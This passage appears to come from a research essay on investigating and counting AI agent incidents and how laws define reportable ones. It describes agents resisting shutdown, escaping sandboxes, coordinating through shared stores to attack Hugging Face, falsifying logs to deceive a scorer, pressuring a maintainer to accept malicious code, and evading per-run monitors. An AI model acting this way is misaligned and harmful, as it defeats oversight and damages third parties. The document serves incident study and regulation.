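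These logs record wrong answers to ordinary questions, not broken limits, so accuracy on control failures could be higher or lower. Even a perfect reader would have trouble applying the definition, because it covers only the agents' own steps. In case B, the fault was in the recovery program, which the definition excludes, and neither run made a correctable error.

In case C, a different step by any of the four runs would have kept the customer records off the stranger's server. Under the definition, the run that wrote the copying script is decisive only because it acted first. In the later part of the July intrusion, by contrast, very few steps would count as decisive, because hundreds of agents had the same method and credentials, and correcting one agent's step would not have stopped the others. That suggests looking at the channel that spread the method, which again is not something an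 agent did at a particular step.

### A test for whether something is an agent

Finding what caused a failure doesn't show whether that cause was pursuing anything. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test for this that does not depend on what the system is made of. Roughly, agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. A stone that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it wouldn't change its size if the pipe were wider.

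They express the idea with causal diagrams. An ordinary causal diagram shows which events influence which others. Theirs also includes the rules by which each event depends on its causes, which an experimenter can change. If changing the rule that links an action to its outcome also changes how the system chooses the action, and the choice stops responding to changes in the outcome once the action can no longer affect it, then the system was choosing the action for the sake of that outcome.

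The recovery program in case B fails this test because it would start a new run even if that deleted all the work done so far. It defeats the order to stop, but staying on is not its aim. One could object that its programmer would have written it differently if restarts deleted work. Kenton and colleagues recognise that the verdict can depend on whether one includes the process that created the system. If we include the programmer, it is the programmer who adapts, and the program still does not adapt once it is running.

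In case A, the model edited the script that was about to shut it down. To apply the test, a researcher would tell the agent that editing the script causes an immediate shutdown, while leaving it alone allows time to finish the sums. If the agent still edits the script, it may be following a habit learned in training, or it may have misunderstood the message. If it leaves the script alone, its original edit was probably a means to an end. Another version could test whether that end was finishing the task or staying on, by making the edit keep the agent running but erase the sums. Google DeepMind ran a similar control experiment, in which the models did not resist shutdown once they had submitted their answers.

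When a model like the one in case A runs inside a recovery program like the one in case B, the combined system can be an agent with respect to some behaviours and not others. It may adapt its work on the sums to whatever helps finish them, which would make it an agent with respect to the sums. But its return after every stop does not adapt to anything, so it would be misleading to say that the system wants to survive, even though it has other goals.

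To run the test, an experimenter must be able to change what actions do and make the agent aware of the change. A log records only one set of effects, so it can suggest an answer but not confirm it.

### What an incident report has to record

Laboratory results on simulated tasks also may not hold for real ones. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that when the organisation assessed risks at AI companies, it put little weight on synthetic demonstrations of misalignment or benchmarks of what models tend to do, and relied more on real incidents. Real incidents can support a comparison between parts only if the incident reports contain enough detail to repeat the run with something changed.

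| Record | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint of the model, with settings such as reasoning effort | Run the same weights again, or put others in their place |
| Scaffold version, prompts, retry and restart rules, and every shortened history | Change one of these while keeping the rest |
| Every out-of-scope attempt, including those that a barrier blocked | Separate what the agent tried from what the environment allowed |
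| Every order to stop and every attempt by the agent to stop, with the scaffold's response | Tell a disobedient model from a lost command |
| Channels between runs, with the time and the reader of each message | Trace influence, and repeat the run with the channel cut |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training, and one product name can cover many checkpoints. The model that tried eight times to abandon an impossible exercise was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so tests of the released version might not reproduce its behaviour. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Outsiders sometimes don't even know which model was involved. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*,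 a public collection of cases found on the open internet, includes a series of newspaper archive searches for which both the model and the operator are unknown.

Incident reports seldom include blocked attempts, since most are written because an attempt succeeded. None of the 22 incident reports in Bouke's audit gave the number of out-of-scope attempts before the successful one, or the number that a barrier stopped. The reports therefore show that the boundary failed, but not whether the agent tried once or a thousand times. Research evaluations were only slightly better. Of the 102 in the audit, 11 scored blocked attempts separately from successful ones and another 12 did so in part. A record of failed attempts can be useful on its own. Another of Transluce's cases describes models from three developers trying to get past registration and bot checks on a US government website during benchmark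 runs. The case does not establish that any of them succeeded, so a list of breaches would leave it out.

Records of stopping have similar gaps. Five of the 22 reports do not mention whether the agent stopped or carried on. Only one shows whether the agent had a way to stop, and only because the stop command failed. Nine do not make clear whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits. A second reader coded the same reports without seeing the first reader's answers, and the two agreed on this last point in only 55% of cases. Much of their disagreement was over whether to infer an answer when the report did not state one.

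Bouke's minimum list for incident reports would fill several of these gaps. It covers whether the task was possible within its limits, whether the agent had a way to stop and used it, how the boundary failed, how many agents took part, what channel they shared, and when the incident happened and came to light. With these items, investigators can describe failures in comparable terms, but to repeat a failure they also need the checkpoint and the scaffold's settings, which the list omits.

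In Case B, a log of the operator's order, the first run's closing message and the text given to the second run would be enough to show that the order never reached the second run, without anyone examining the weights. If the log contained only the work that continued, the agent would seem to have ignored its operator.

### METR's proposal and its first inquiry

METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* on 28 July 2026, before its inquiry at OpenAI began. Propensity here means roughly what a model will try to do, as a UK AISI researcher defines it in *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*. It is closer to Bouke's probability of an attempt than to the probability of an escape.

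A damaging action does not by itself establish a propensity. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a model may have had a harmless reason for the action, and that closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly found such reasons. METR's proposal accordingly has two parts, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. Investigators would first establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards. This part would also cover how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the origin of the behaviour in training and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would address it.

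For this, METR wants investigators to be able to read full transcripts, interview staff, run every involved model in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind. In the most thorough investigations, developers would retrain the model without parts of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. This resembles the model swap, except that the two sets of weights would differ in a known way. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

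In their inquiry into the July intrusion, METR and Redwood Research could not query the research model that most of the attackers ran on, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it either. They therefore could not rerun that model alone, without the message board or in a different scaffold, so their conclusions about the group's influence rest on tracing messages and on the order of events.

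OpenAI also limited the inquiry's subject. The seven questions covered the models, their prompts, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, the contribution of the test itself. The scope excluded the origin of the behaviour in training, possible remedies, the wider pattern of similar incidents and whether the agents would have done more serious harm. The inquiry could therefore produce a good deal of evidence about the environment and the group, but the public has only OpenAI's own account of its training runs as evidence on whether the habit came from the weights.

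Another weakness is that the investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read in six days, so they gave much of the work to AI agents. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, described this analysis as "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, because the attackers' own reasoning often swayed it. The estimate that about 60% of the attackers mainly wanted information about the scorer depends on interpretation, so it deserves less confidence than the timeline, which relies on message times.

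Agents had also falsified some of the records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR examined, they had made the log show one command while a different one ran, or had altered the result. All the cases METR noticed were small tests, and the steps that prepared them were still visible. But its search missed some falsifications the investigators already knew about, and more careful ones would have been harder to find. Some transcripts also lacked part of the agent's activity because a container reset had wiped the most recent entries.

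The agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, and METR saw no case in which it was to deceive a person. The agents made little effort to change the record of their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. Investigators therefore had a fuller record of the agents' reasoning than of their actions. A later model that expects people to read its reasoning might alter that record.

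False log entries especially undermine the comparisons that separate one part from another. If a log shows a harmless command where a forbidden one ran, the agent appears to have made fewer out-of-scope attempts than it did, and a barrier that failed appears never to have been tested. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping a second record, such as a log of network traffic, on machines the agents cannot reach and comparing the two. In October 2026, METR argued that developers should treat their tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure.

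## How does the choice of unit change which incidents count?

Two investigators can agree on every line of a log and still report different numbers of failures, because one might count harmful actions while the other counts runs, models or test campaigns. Lists of incidents have the same problem, and a single list can mix several units.

### The 22 incidents in Bouke's audit

Bouke searched for incidents dated between 1 January 2025 and 26 September 2026. An event qualified if an agent used its tools to do something its operator had not approved, or tried to. The event also needed a primary source, such as a report by the developer, the evaluator or a regulator.

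Twenty-two incidents qualified. In 20 of them the agent had an effect outside its approved scope, and the other two were experiments whose effects stayed inside a sandbox by design. Seven incidents involved several agents. In 13 of the 22, the agents carried on when they could have stopped or asked a human, and in nine it is unknown whether the task was possible within its limits. Only one incident happened in deployment and the rest come from evaluations, internal tests and training, so the list mostly shows how agents behave before release or under test.

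The audit is a single-author preprint, and one auditor first extracted the data from the reports. The second reader agreed with the first in 86% of cases on whether several agents took part, 77% on whether the agent stopped, and 55% on whether the task was possible. The count of seven is therefore the most reliable, followed by the count of thirteen and then the count of nine.

The audit's rows describe different kinds of things. One row covers three intrusions into real systems by Google's Gemini, and another covers four runs of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's models take up five rows, four from security tests and one from the document Anthropic published about Claude 4, while several cases from a METR risk report share a single row. Some events involving OpenAI's agents may appear in two rows. The Hugging Face row is dated May 2026, when the activity that preceded the intrusion began, and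 a separate row covers agents that wrote to a shared repository that month.

Counting Gemini's intrusions and Opus 4.7's runs separately would raise the total from 22 to 27. Grouping incidents by the fault in their environment would lower it. Six rows come from Irregular's security exercises, four with Claude models, one with Gemini and one with Meta's Muse Spark. If the same misconfiguration caused all six, they count as one failure of a test environment, and the total falls to 17.

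The inclusion rule also affects which failures can appear in an audit. In case C, four runs together sent customer records to a stranger, but none of them tried to exceed its scope. An auditor looking for an agent that overstepped might leave that case out. In all seven multi-agent incidents in the audit, the agents had improvised a channel that the environment was not meant to provide, which a reviewer could have noticed in a single transcript. The audit therefore can't show how common failures like case C are.

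### One test campaign, several totals

Another row comes from tests that UK AISI ran between 25 and 28 July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it gave agents a security challenge on two simulated networks to compare an established network with a new one. Seven models made 122 runs in total. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full abilities.

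In the most serious case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI counted the cases in several ways and found no harm from any of them.

| Unit | Number with unsanctioned behaviour | Total tested |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 19 | Not counted |
| Run | 10 | 122 |
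| Model | 2 | 7 |
| Testing campaign | 1 | Not stated |

All of these totals are correct. The count of 19 actions suggests that the model misbehaved repeatedly, but only 10 runs included such an action and about 92% had none. *Deviant Machines* (2026) groups recent incidents into "complexes" and counts the whole campaign as one complex. AISI cautions that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents", because most came from a single line of activity by one agent.

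A list of sandbox escapes would include none of these incidents. The agents went beyond what they were supposed to do on the internet, but the technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), describes internet access as a deliberate part of the tests and "not due to sandbox escape".

Dividing the totals by model gives a clearer but still imperfect comparison. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Counted by run, Mythos 5 had nine offending runs out of 43 (21%), Sol had one out of 35 (3%) and the other five models combined had none out of 44. If the ten offending runs had been spread at random over the 78 runs of Mythos 5 and Sol, Sol would have had one or none only about 2% of the time, so the models seem to differ.

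But the calculation wrongly assumes that the runs were independent. One Mythos 5 run published an access token for an account it had created on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Socket's *UK Cyber Test* reports that agents in other, supposedly isolated runs found the token, took over the account and used a shared repository to leave each other instructions. One of these agents was running Sol, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a commentary on AISI's technical report. Sol might have had no offending run without that account, and some of Mythos 5's nine runs may also have depended on it.

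Chaos Labs also reports that the same run created 145 repositories, so a count of the objects that agents left behind would be far higher than 19. That count would mostly measure how active that one run was.

### Ten incidents under three rules

The unit can also decide whether an incident counts. The table below applies three rules to ten of Bouke's rows. Under the model rule, an incident counts only if tests have shown a disposition in the model, meaning that the behaviour recurs when researchers vary the context and that they have compared the model with others. Under the agent rule, an incident counts if a model and its scaffold together exceeded their limits or continued after they should have stopped. Under the group rule, an incident counts if several runs influenced one another and exceeded their limits as a result.

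| Incident | Model rule | Agent rule | Group rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | Cannot be told from the report | Yes, about 700 runs | Yes |
| UK AISI tests | Yes | Yes, 10 runs | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5, malicious package | Yes | Yes, 1 run | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7, attack on a company | Cannot be told from the report | Yes, 4 runs | Cannot be told from the report |
| Claude Opus 4.6, failed stop command | Cannot be told from the report | Yes, 1 run | No |
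| Gemini, Irregular tests | Cannot be told from the report | Yes, 3 intrusions | No |
| Muse Spark, Irregular tests | Cannot be told from the report | Yes | No |
| OpenAI agent, Australian statistics portal | Cannot be told from the report | Yes | Cannot be told from the report |
| Palisade's shutdown tests | Yes, for some models | Yes, inside the sandbox | No |
| Deleted production database | Cannot be told from the report | Yes | No |

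All ten incidents count under the agent rule, three under the model rule and two under the group rule. The group total could rise to four if the unclear cases turn out to involve groups. The agent rule includes every incident partly because Bouke's inclusion rule is similar to it.

The Hugging Face intrusion counts under the agent and group rules, as explained earlier. Whether it counts under the model rule is less certain. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that some of this probing had earned a reward. This suggests that the model is disposed to such probing, but outsiders could not run the model, and OpenAI has not published how often it does this in different contexts alongside rates for other models.

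In August, the model rule would have given the AISI tests the same verdict. The verdict changed with AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took a summary of the Mythos 5 run from just before it submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary with simulated tools and attacked in every sample, even with 16 such additions. When the researchers asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Adding an explicit order not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

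Because the disposition survives so much contrary evidence, it is reasonable to ascribe it to the model, but it is not unique to Mythos 5. Five of the six other models in this experiment also attacked frequently in situations where they said, if asked, that doing so would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, though Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected a test of its alignment. All these runs started from a history that Mythos 5 had written, so they show what the models do once an attack is under way. To test whether models would start one, the researchers built 100 other simulated scenarios and again found the same kind of attack in models besides Mythos 5.

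These results make the July figures for individual models harder to interpret. A model with no offending runs may have had no tendency to attack, or it may never have reached the point where it would have done so.

Anthropic's reruns and simulated tasks support counting the malicious package under the model rule, at least in security work. Two of the three incidents that count under this rule therefore involve Mythos 5, and someone counting reckless models would count those two as one. The package incident does not count under the group rule because only one run uploaded the package.

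Opus 4.7 attacked less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, but those reruns all started from one incident and cover too narrow a range of contexts to show a disposition. Bouke codes the incident as involving a single agent. However, in one run, the agent found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had created, so runs may have influenced each other.

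The incidents involving Gemini, Muse Spark and an early version of Opus 4.6 all count under the agent rule because each agent affected systems outside its exercise. None involved a group. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to stop eight times, which is evidence against a disposition to carry on, but Anthropic has not yet studied why it went on to attack an outside machine. Gemini withdrew whenever it recognised a system as real, but without reruns nobody can say how far this caution extends or why it broke in. Meta has published even less about Muse Spark.

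In the Australian case, Bouke records an effect outside the approved scope but marks the number of agents as unknown. OpenAI did not detect the 18 June event until 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September.

Palisade's tests count under the model rule because Palisade compared several models under several instructions, though the disposition it found is narrow. Under the agent rule, the tests count as shutdown resistance but not as a containment breach, since nothing left the sandbox. They are in one of the two rows without an outside effect, so an auditor who counted only breaches would leave them out.

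The deleted database is the only case from deployment. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) appears to list the same event, in which a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted live data despite repeated instructions to change nothing. One such event is enough for the agent rule, but the model rule would require someone to run the same weights elsewhere.

Counting runs instead of incidents changes the table again. The Hugging Face intrusion accounts for about 97% of the known runs if we exclude Palisade's experiments and count each of Gemini's intrusions as one run. Any average over those runs, such as the share with an impossible task, would almost entirely reflect that intrusion.

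### When is a breach a repeated breach?

People take a repeated failure more seriously than a single one, because it suggests a cause that is still present. Whether OpenAI's agents repeated a breach in 2026 depends on what must stay the same for a second breach to count as a repeat. OpenAI's technical report describes the following sequence, in which most of the activity passed through the software store the runs shared.

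| Date | What agents did | Connection with earlier events |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run tried to reach the internet through the store and failed, but left a file there | Agents had first written a file to the store on 20 April |
| 12–13 May | An agent in another training run left a note asking for a missing file, and others found such notes and added their own | Same store, different runs |
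| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the store | They relied partly on information from the notes |
| 26 June | Agents taking a security test gained administrator access to the store | Same store, different flaw |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | Rebuilt store, another flaw, and a model trained while agents were using the earlier board |
| 19 July | Agents running a different model regained administrator access | They used keys and code that earlier agents had left |

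If the unit is the run, this account shows no repeat from one date to the next, because each date involved different runs. Each run began without the others' experience unless it found something they had left behind.

If the unit is the model, there is probably one repeat. An agent running the internal research model took part on 26 June, and the same model drove most of the July attack. OpenAI refers to a family of checkpoints, though, so the weights may not have been identical. The agents in May were still in training, which changes the weights, so on a strict view the May model is not the July model, while on a looser view both belong to a line of models that kept a behaviour training had rewarded. The breach on 19 July was the first in this sequence by the model involved, so counting by model would not make it a repeat.

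If the unit is the group, which incidents count depends on what connects its members. OpenAI took the store that held the first message board offline on 5 July and replaced it with a rebuilt one the next day. Agents set up another board on 8 July, so if a group is defined by live communication, there were two separate groups. The agents of 19 July could not reply to the earlier agents, but they used what those agents had left. This one-way influence was enough for a new breach, but it is a weak basis for calling all these agents one group.

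If the unit is the environment, incidents can still be counted by flaw or by service. Agents used different technical flaws on 26 May, on 26 June and in July, but the same service, the store, was involved each time. On 27 June, after an alert, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to a security test whose agents were using the store as a message board and a way into the network. They advised that the run did not need to stop. This was the run's first incident but the store's fourth in about seven weeks, and the store's count would have been a stronger reason to take the store away from the agents.

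As the target, Hugging Face could count three occasions when one company's agents used exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users: on 13 May, on 26 May and in July. It could count all three even though OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected with the intrusion.

Even the events of the first date, 8 May, are hard to count. The agent failed to reach the internet but wrote to the store. Bouke interprets this single run as a blocked attempt through one channel and a partial escape through another. Someone who counts only contact with outside systems would record no breach that day.

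### What to divide by

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of opportunities for failure, usually counted as runs, models or deployments. A deployment is one organisation's use of an agent for a continuing purpose.

In the AISI tests, the failure rate was 8% per run and 29% per model. The rate per model is higher because each model had about 17 runs on average, and one bad run was enough to count against it. Someone planning another test would want the overall rate per run, while someone choosing between models would want each model's rate per run. Neither of these rates gives the rate per deployment, because AISI tested the models in conditions that the public does not have.

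Suppose an agent fails in one run out of 10,000, and 100 companies each use it for 50,000 independent runs a year. Each company can expect five failures a year and has a more than 99% chance of at least one. If each company's use counts as one deployment, the agent would fail in 0.01% of runs but in nearly all deployments. A developer could publish the rate per run and a critic the rate per deployment, and both would be accurate.

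An investigator also has to decide which runs had a chance to fail. According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs covered those that could potentially have reached the internet, which excluded runs where this type of breach was impossible. Counting only runs that came across a real system would give a higher failure rate. In the Hugging Face case, the 700 attackers were about 58% of the agents on the message board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of runs, and if the total was 20,000, the attackers were 3.5% of them. The 58% figure describes agents that had seen what the others were doing.

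Runs also vary in length. The Mythos 5 run that attacked the open-source project lasted more than 30 hours, but a rate per run gives it the same weight as a ten-minute run. Dividing by attempts would be fairer if people agreed on what an attempt is. Bouke found 17 units of attempt in 102 evaluations, including a single tool call and a minute of clock time, and failure rates in these units are not comparable.

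Public incident registries usually don't record how many times systems were used in total. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 records of agent failures and security weaknesses. In 336 of them a generative AI system itself acted, and 81 of these (24%) involved actual harm. The share was 54% for systems classed as fully autonomous and 8% for assistants. This difference doesn't show that autonomy makes agents several times as dangerous, because the registry leaves out the far larger number of uses in which nothing went wrong and mixes different kinds of disclosure. In the full registry, only 2 of the 199 weaknesses that researchers or vendors reported responsibly had caused harm, compared with 87 of the 92 safety failures without an attacker. Fully autonomous systems had many more records of the harmful kinds than some other groups did, so Kumar and colleagues do not treat the difference as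 an effect of autonomy.

### One fault counted many times, and a failure not counted at all

If each agent is the unit, the 700 attackers on Hugging Face could be counted as 700 failures. Treating those failures as independent would make an analyst far too confident about their causes, because most of the agents ran on the same model, and they shared a store and a set of exposed credentials. If one agent had not posted those credentials, hundreds of the failures might not have happened.

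Registers avoid counting the same incident more than once by merging records. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidate records and merged 115 duplicates. They also give each campaign one record, however many objects it leaves behind. The drawback is that an intrusion by one agent counts the same as an intrusion by 700.

Some dependence remains even after merging. The 95% interval for their 24% figure runs from 20% to 29% if every record is independent, but it widened to between 15% and 38% when they treated records from the same website as a block. One would expect an interval that wide from roughly 50 independent records, not 336. Analysts could also treat runs that share a message board or a faulty environment as a block, as long as the records show which runs those were.

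The opposite error is to miss an incident because each run stays below the threshold for counting. Suppose a company's monitor raises an alert if a run sends more than 1,000 customer records to an outside address. Twenty runs each send 60 records to the same address, because each has found instructions that an earlier run left in a shared folder. The company has lost 1,200 records, but its failure rate is zero out of 20 because the monitor checks each run separately.

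Lowering the threshold to 50 records would also give the wrong count, because the monitor would raise 20 alerts for one leak with one cause. No threshold applied to single runs would count the leak exactly once. To do that, the monitor would have to add up the records sent to each destination across all runs.

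## Which unit do laws, company frameworks and incident registers use?

Reporting laws set a threshold, usually a level of harm, and use a term such as "frontier model" or "AI system" to define what the threshold applies to. Developers need not report a failure below the threshold, whichever term the law uses. Above it, whether a faulty scaffold or a group of agents counts can depend on the term. Most of this wording is new and untested, so applying it to a difficult case requires interpretation.

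### "A frontier model" in California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It requires developers to report each "critical safety incident". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
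- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- "loss of control of a frontier model" that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". The model must also be giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

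A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The law is less clear about whether "model" means only what the developer trained or the whole agent. It defines an AI model as a "machine-based system" whose outputs can influence its surroundings, which could include a scaffold. But it also distinguishes a model from "other software", and it excludes harm caused by the two in combination if the model did not materially contribute. The narrower reading fits the text better, since a scaffold is other software. However, that exclusion applies only to catastrophic risk, and the law does not define "loss of control". A scaffold that ignores a stop order might therefore still cause a loss of control of the model inside it.

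New York now has almost the same definition, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers have 72 hours to report an incident after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that it has occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery.

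Neither state has a separate category for groups of agents. New York's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", but nothing equivalent applies to models. Both states require a developer to report an incident that involves "one or more of its frontier models", so a single incident can involve several models. If the models come from two developers, as in the UK AISI tests, each developer would presumably have to report any incident that met the definition, and the state would then have two reports of the same event.

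The words "a single incident" could matter more. Suppose 300 runs of one model each do $4 million of damage to a different company, using a method that one of them posted on a message board. The $1.2 billion total passes the property threshold only if the attacks count as one incident. The message board is a good reason to treat them as one, but neither law defines an incident or sets a rule for grouping runs.

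How incidents are counted could also affect penalties. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a developer fails to report an event that counts as one incident, the maximum is $1 million. If the same event counts as three incidents and each missing report is a separate violation, the maximum is $7 million.

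Only the deception category requires no actual harm. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Deception is therefore the category most likely to cover an event like the July intrusion into Hugging Face, in which agents falsified their logs to fool an automated scorer. Someone would still have to decide whether that scorer is part of the developer's "controls or monitoring", and whether the conduct showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for tests might not apply, because ExploitGym measures hacking ability and wasn't designed to elicit deception.

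This category defines the incident as "a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques". Under a literal reading, 96 falsified transcripts from copies of one model would count as one incident. A regulator might instead count each act of deception separately, which the definition does not rule out.

### "An AI system" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's definition refers to the system. As quoted in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

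- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of legal obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs. A model and its scaffold together easily fit this definition. If a recovery program restarts an agent without the stop order, that could therefore be a malfunction of the system even if the model worked perfectly. The word "indirectly" also makes the Act's causal test looser than California's, which requires that a loss of control cause an injury.

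The duty to report is narrower than the definition, because the European Union's *Article 73* places it only on providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in recruitment and credit scoring. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

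Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers only this duty. According to the draft, the Act's incident monitoring is meant to align "wherever possible" with the reporting framework of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The Commission invited comments on the draft until 7 November 2025.

Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market, have a separate duty. The article quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* requires them to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents". This duty applies to a model's provider, but the definition of a serious incident refers to an AI system. One possible reading is that the failure must occur in a system, and the model's provider must then report how its model was involved. If so, a provider may have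 to report a failure that began in another company's scaffold.

The European Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier to report an incident before anyone has settled whether the model, the scaffold or the environment caused it.

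### What "model" covers in the Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety section, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to providers of models "and not AI systems". But "model" is defined in the glossary as more than the trained weights, so versions with different tools or safeguards count as versions of the same model. The word covers all the versions that together create the risk when a provider assesses risk, but only a single version when it compares models.

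Under this definition, weights with command-line access and the same weights without it are two versions of one model. A developer could not dismiss a failure in the first version as irrelevant to the model just because the second had behaved well. Changing a tool could still produce a new version for comparison.

The chapter defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It includes groups among the sources of risk but has no separate definition of loss of control for a group. Its list of model propensities includes "colluding" with other AI models or systems and failing to coordinate with them. A separate list of affordances and circumstances includes interactions with other AI systems and the ability to run many copies in parallel.

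This approach suits the July intrusion better than case C. OpenAI's research model had a trained habit of working with other agents, which a provider could record as a propensity of that model. The four runs in case C were not inclined to collude, so a provider would have to record their shared folder as a circumstance, and might not notice the folder if each run's behaviour seemed harmless.

Deadlines depend on the harm. Providers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved, or suspects with reasonable likelihood that it was. In the Hugging Face case, The Decoder reports that at least a week passed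 after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. A five-day deadline for reporting the attack could therefore have begun well after the attack.

The cybersecurity deadline does not quite match the Act. The chapter explicitly includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, whether by a model or by someone else, but the Act's definition of a serious incident has no separate category for security breaches, and the Act's definitions prevail. An attack that caused none of the Act's four harms is therefore arguably not reportable, though a provider could take the five-day deadline as a clear sign that it is. Reporting the attack would be safer, especially since an intrusion may well harm property or expose personal data.

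Providers may combine similar incidents in one report if they occur before the reporting deadline for the first. The July intrusion involved about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to Hugging Face's analysis, and agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms. Under the chapter's rules, a provider might cover events on all five platforms in one report. The number of reports would then be a poor measure of the number of victims and an even worse measure of the number of agents.

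### Thresholds in company frameworks

California's law and the European code also set requirements for AI companies' safety frameworks. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models it was meant to cover.

Under both California law and the European code, companies set risk thresholds for the model. California requires frontier model developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million to publish a framework with thresholds for judging "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The European code requires a company to set tiers of systemic risk and decide whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable.

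The scaffold still affects the result, because the code requires testers to bring out the model's abilities with up-to-date methods, including better scaffolding and tools. The tests must also match the conditions in which the company expects people to use the model. In effect, the threshold applies to what a model can do in a good scaffold, so a company could not show that a model is harmless by testing it in one with few tools. The appendix on testing does not mention groups of agents, so a company might test each agent thoroughly without ever letting several of them communicate.

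A capability threshold also differs from a rule for counting incidents, because a model can exceed a threshold for dangerous cyber ability without ever leaving its sandbox, and a model well below the threshold can still break into a badly protected server. The European code connects the two by requiring companies to consider serious incidents when they reassess a model's risks. California requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must send summaries of these assessments to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify.

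### How METR chose its 44 incidents

Public registers can include failures that caused no harm. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. METR collected them for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which assessed agents that AI companies were using internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed models and information.

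| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

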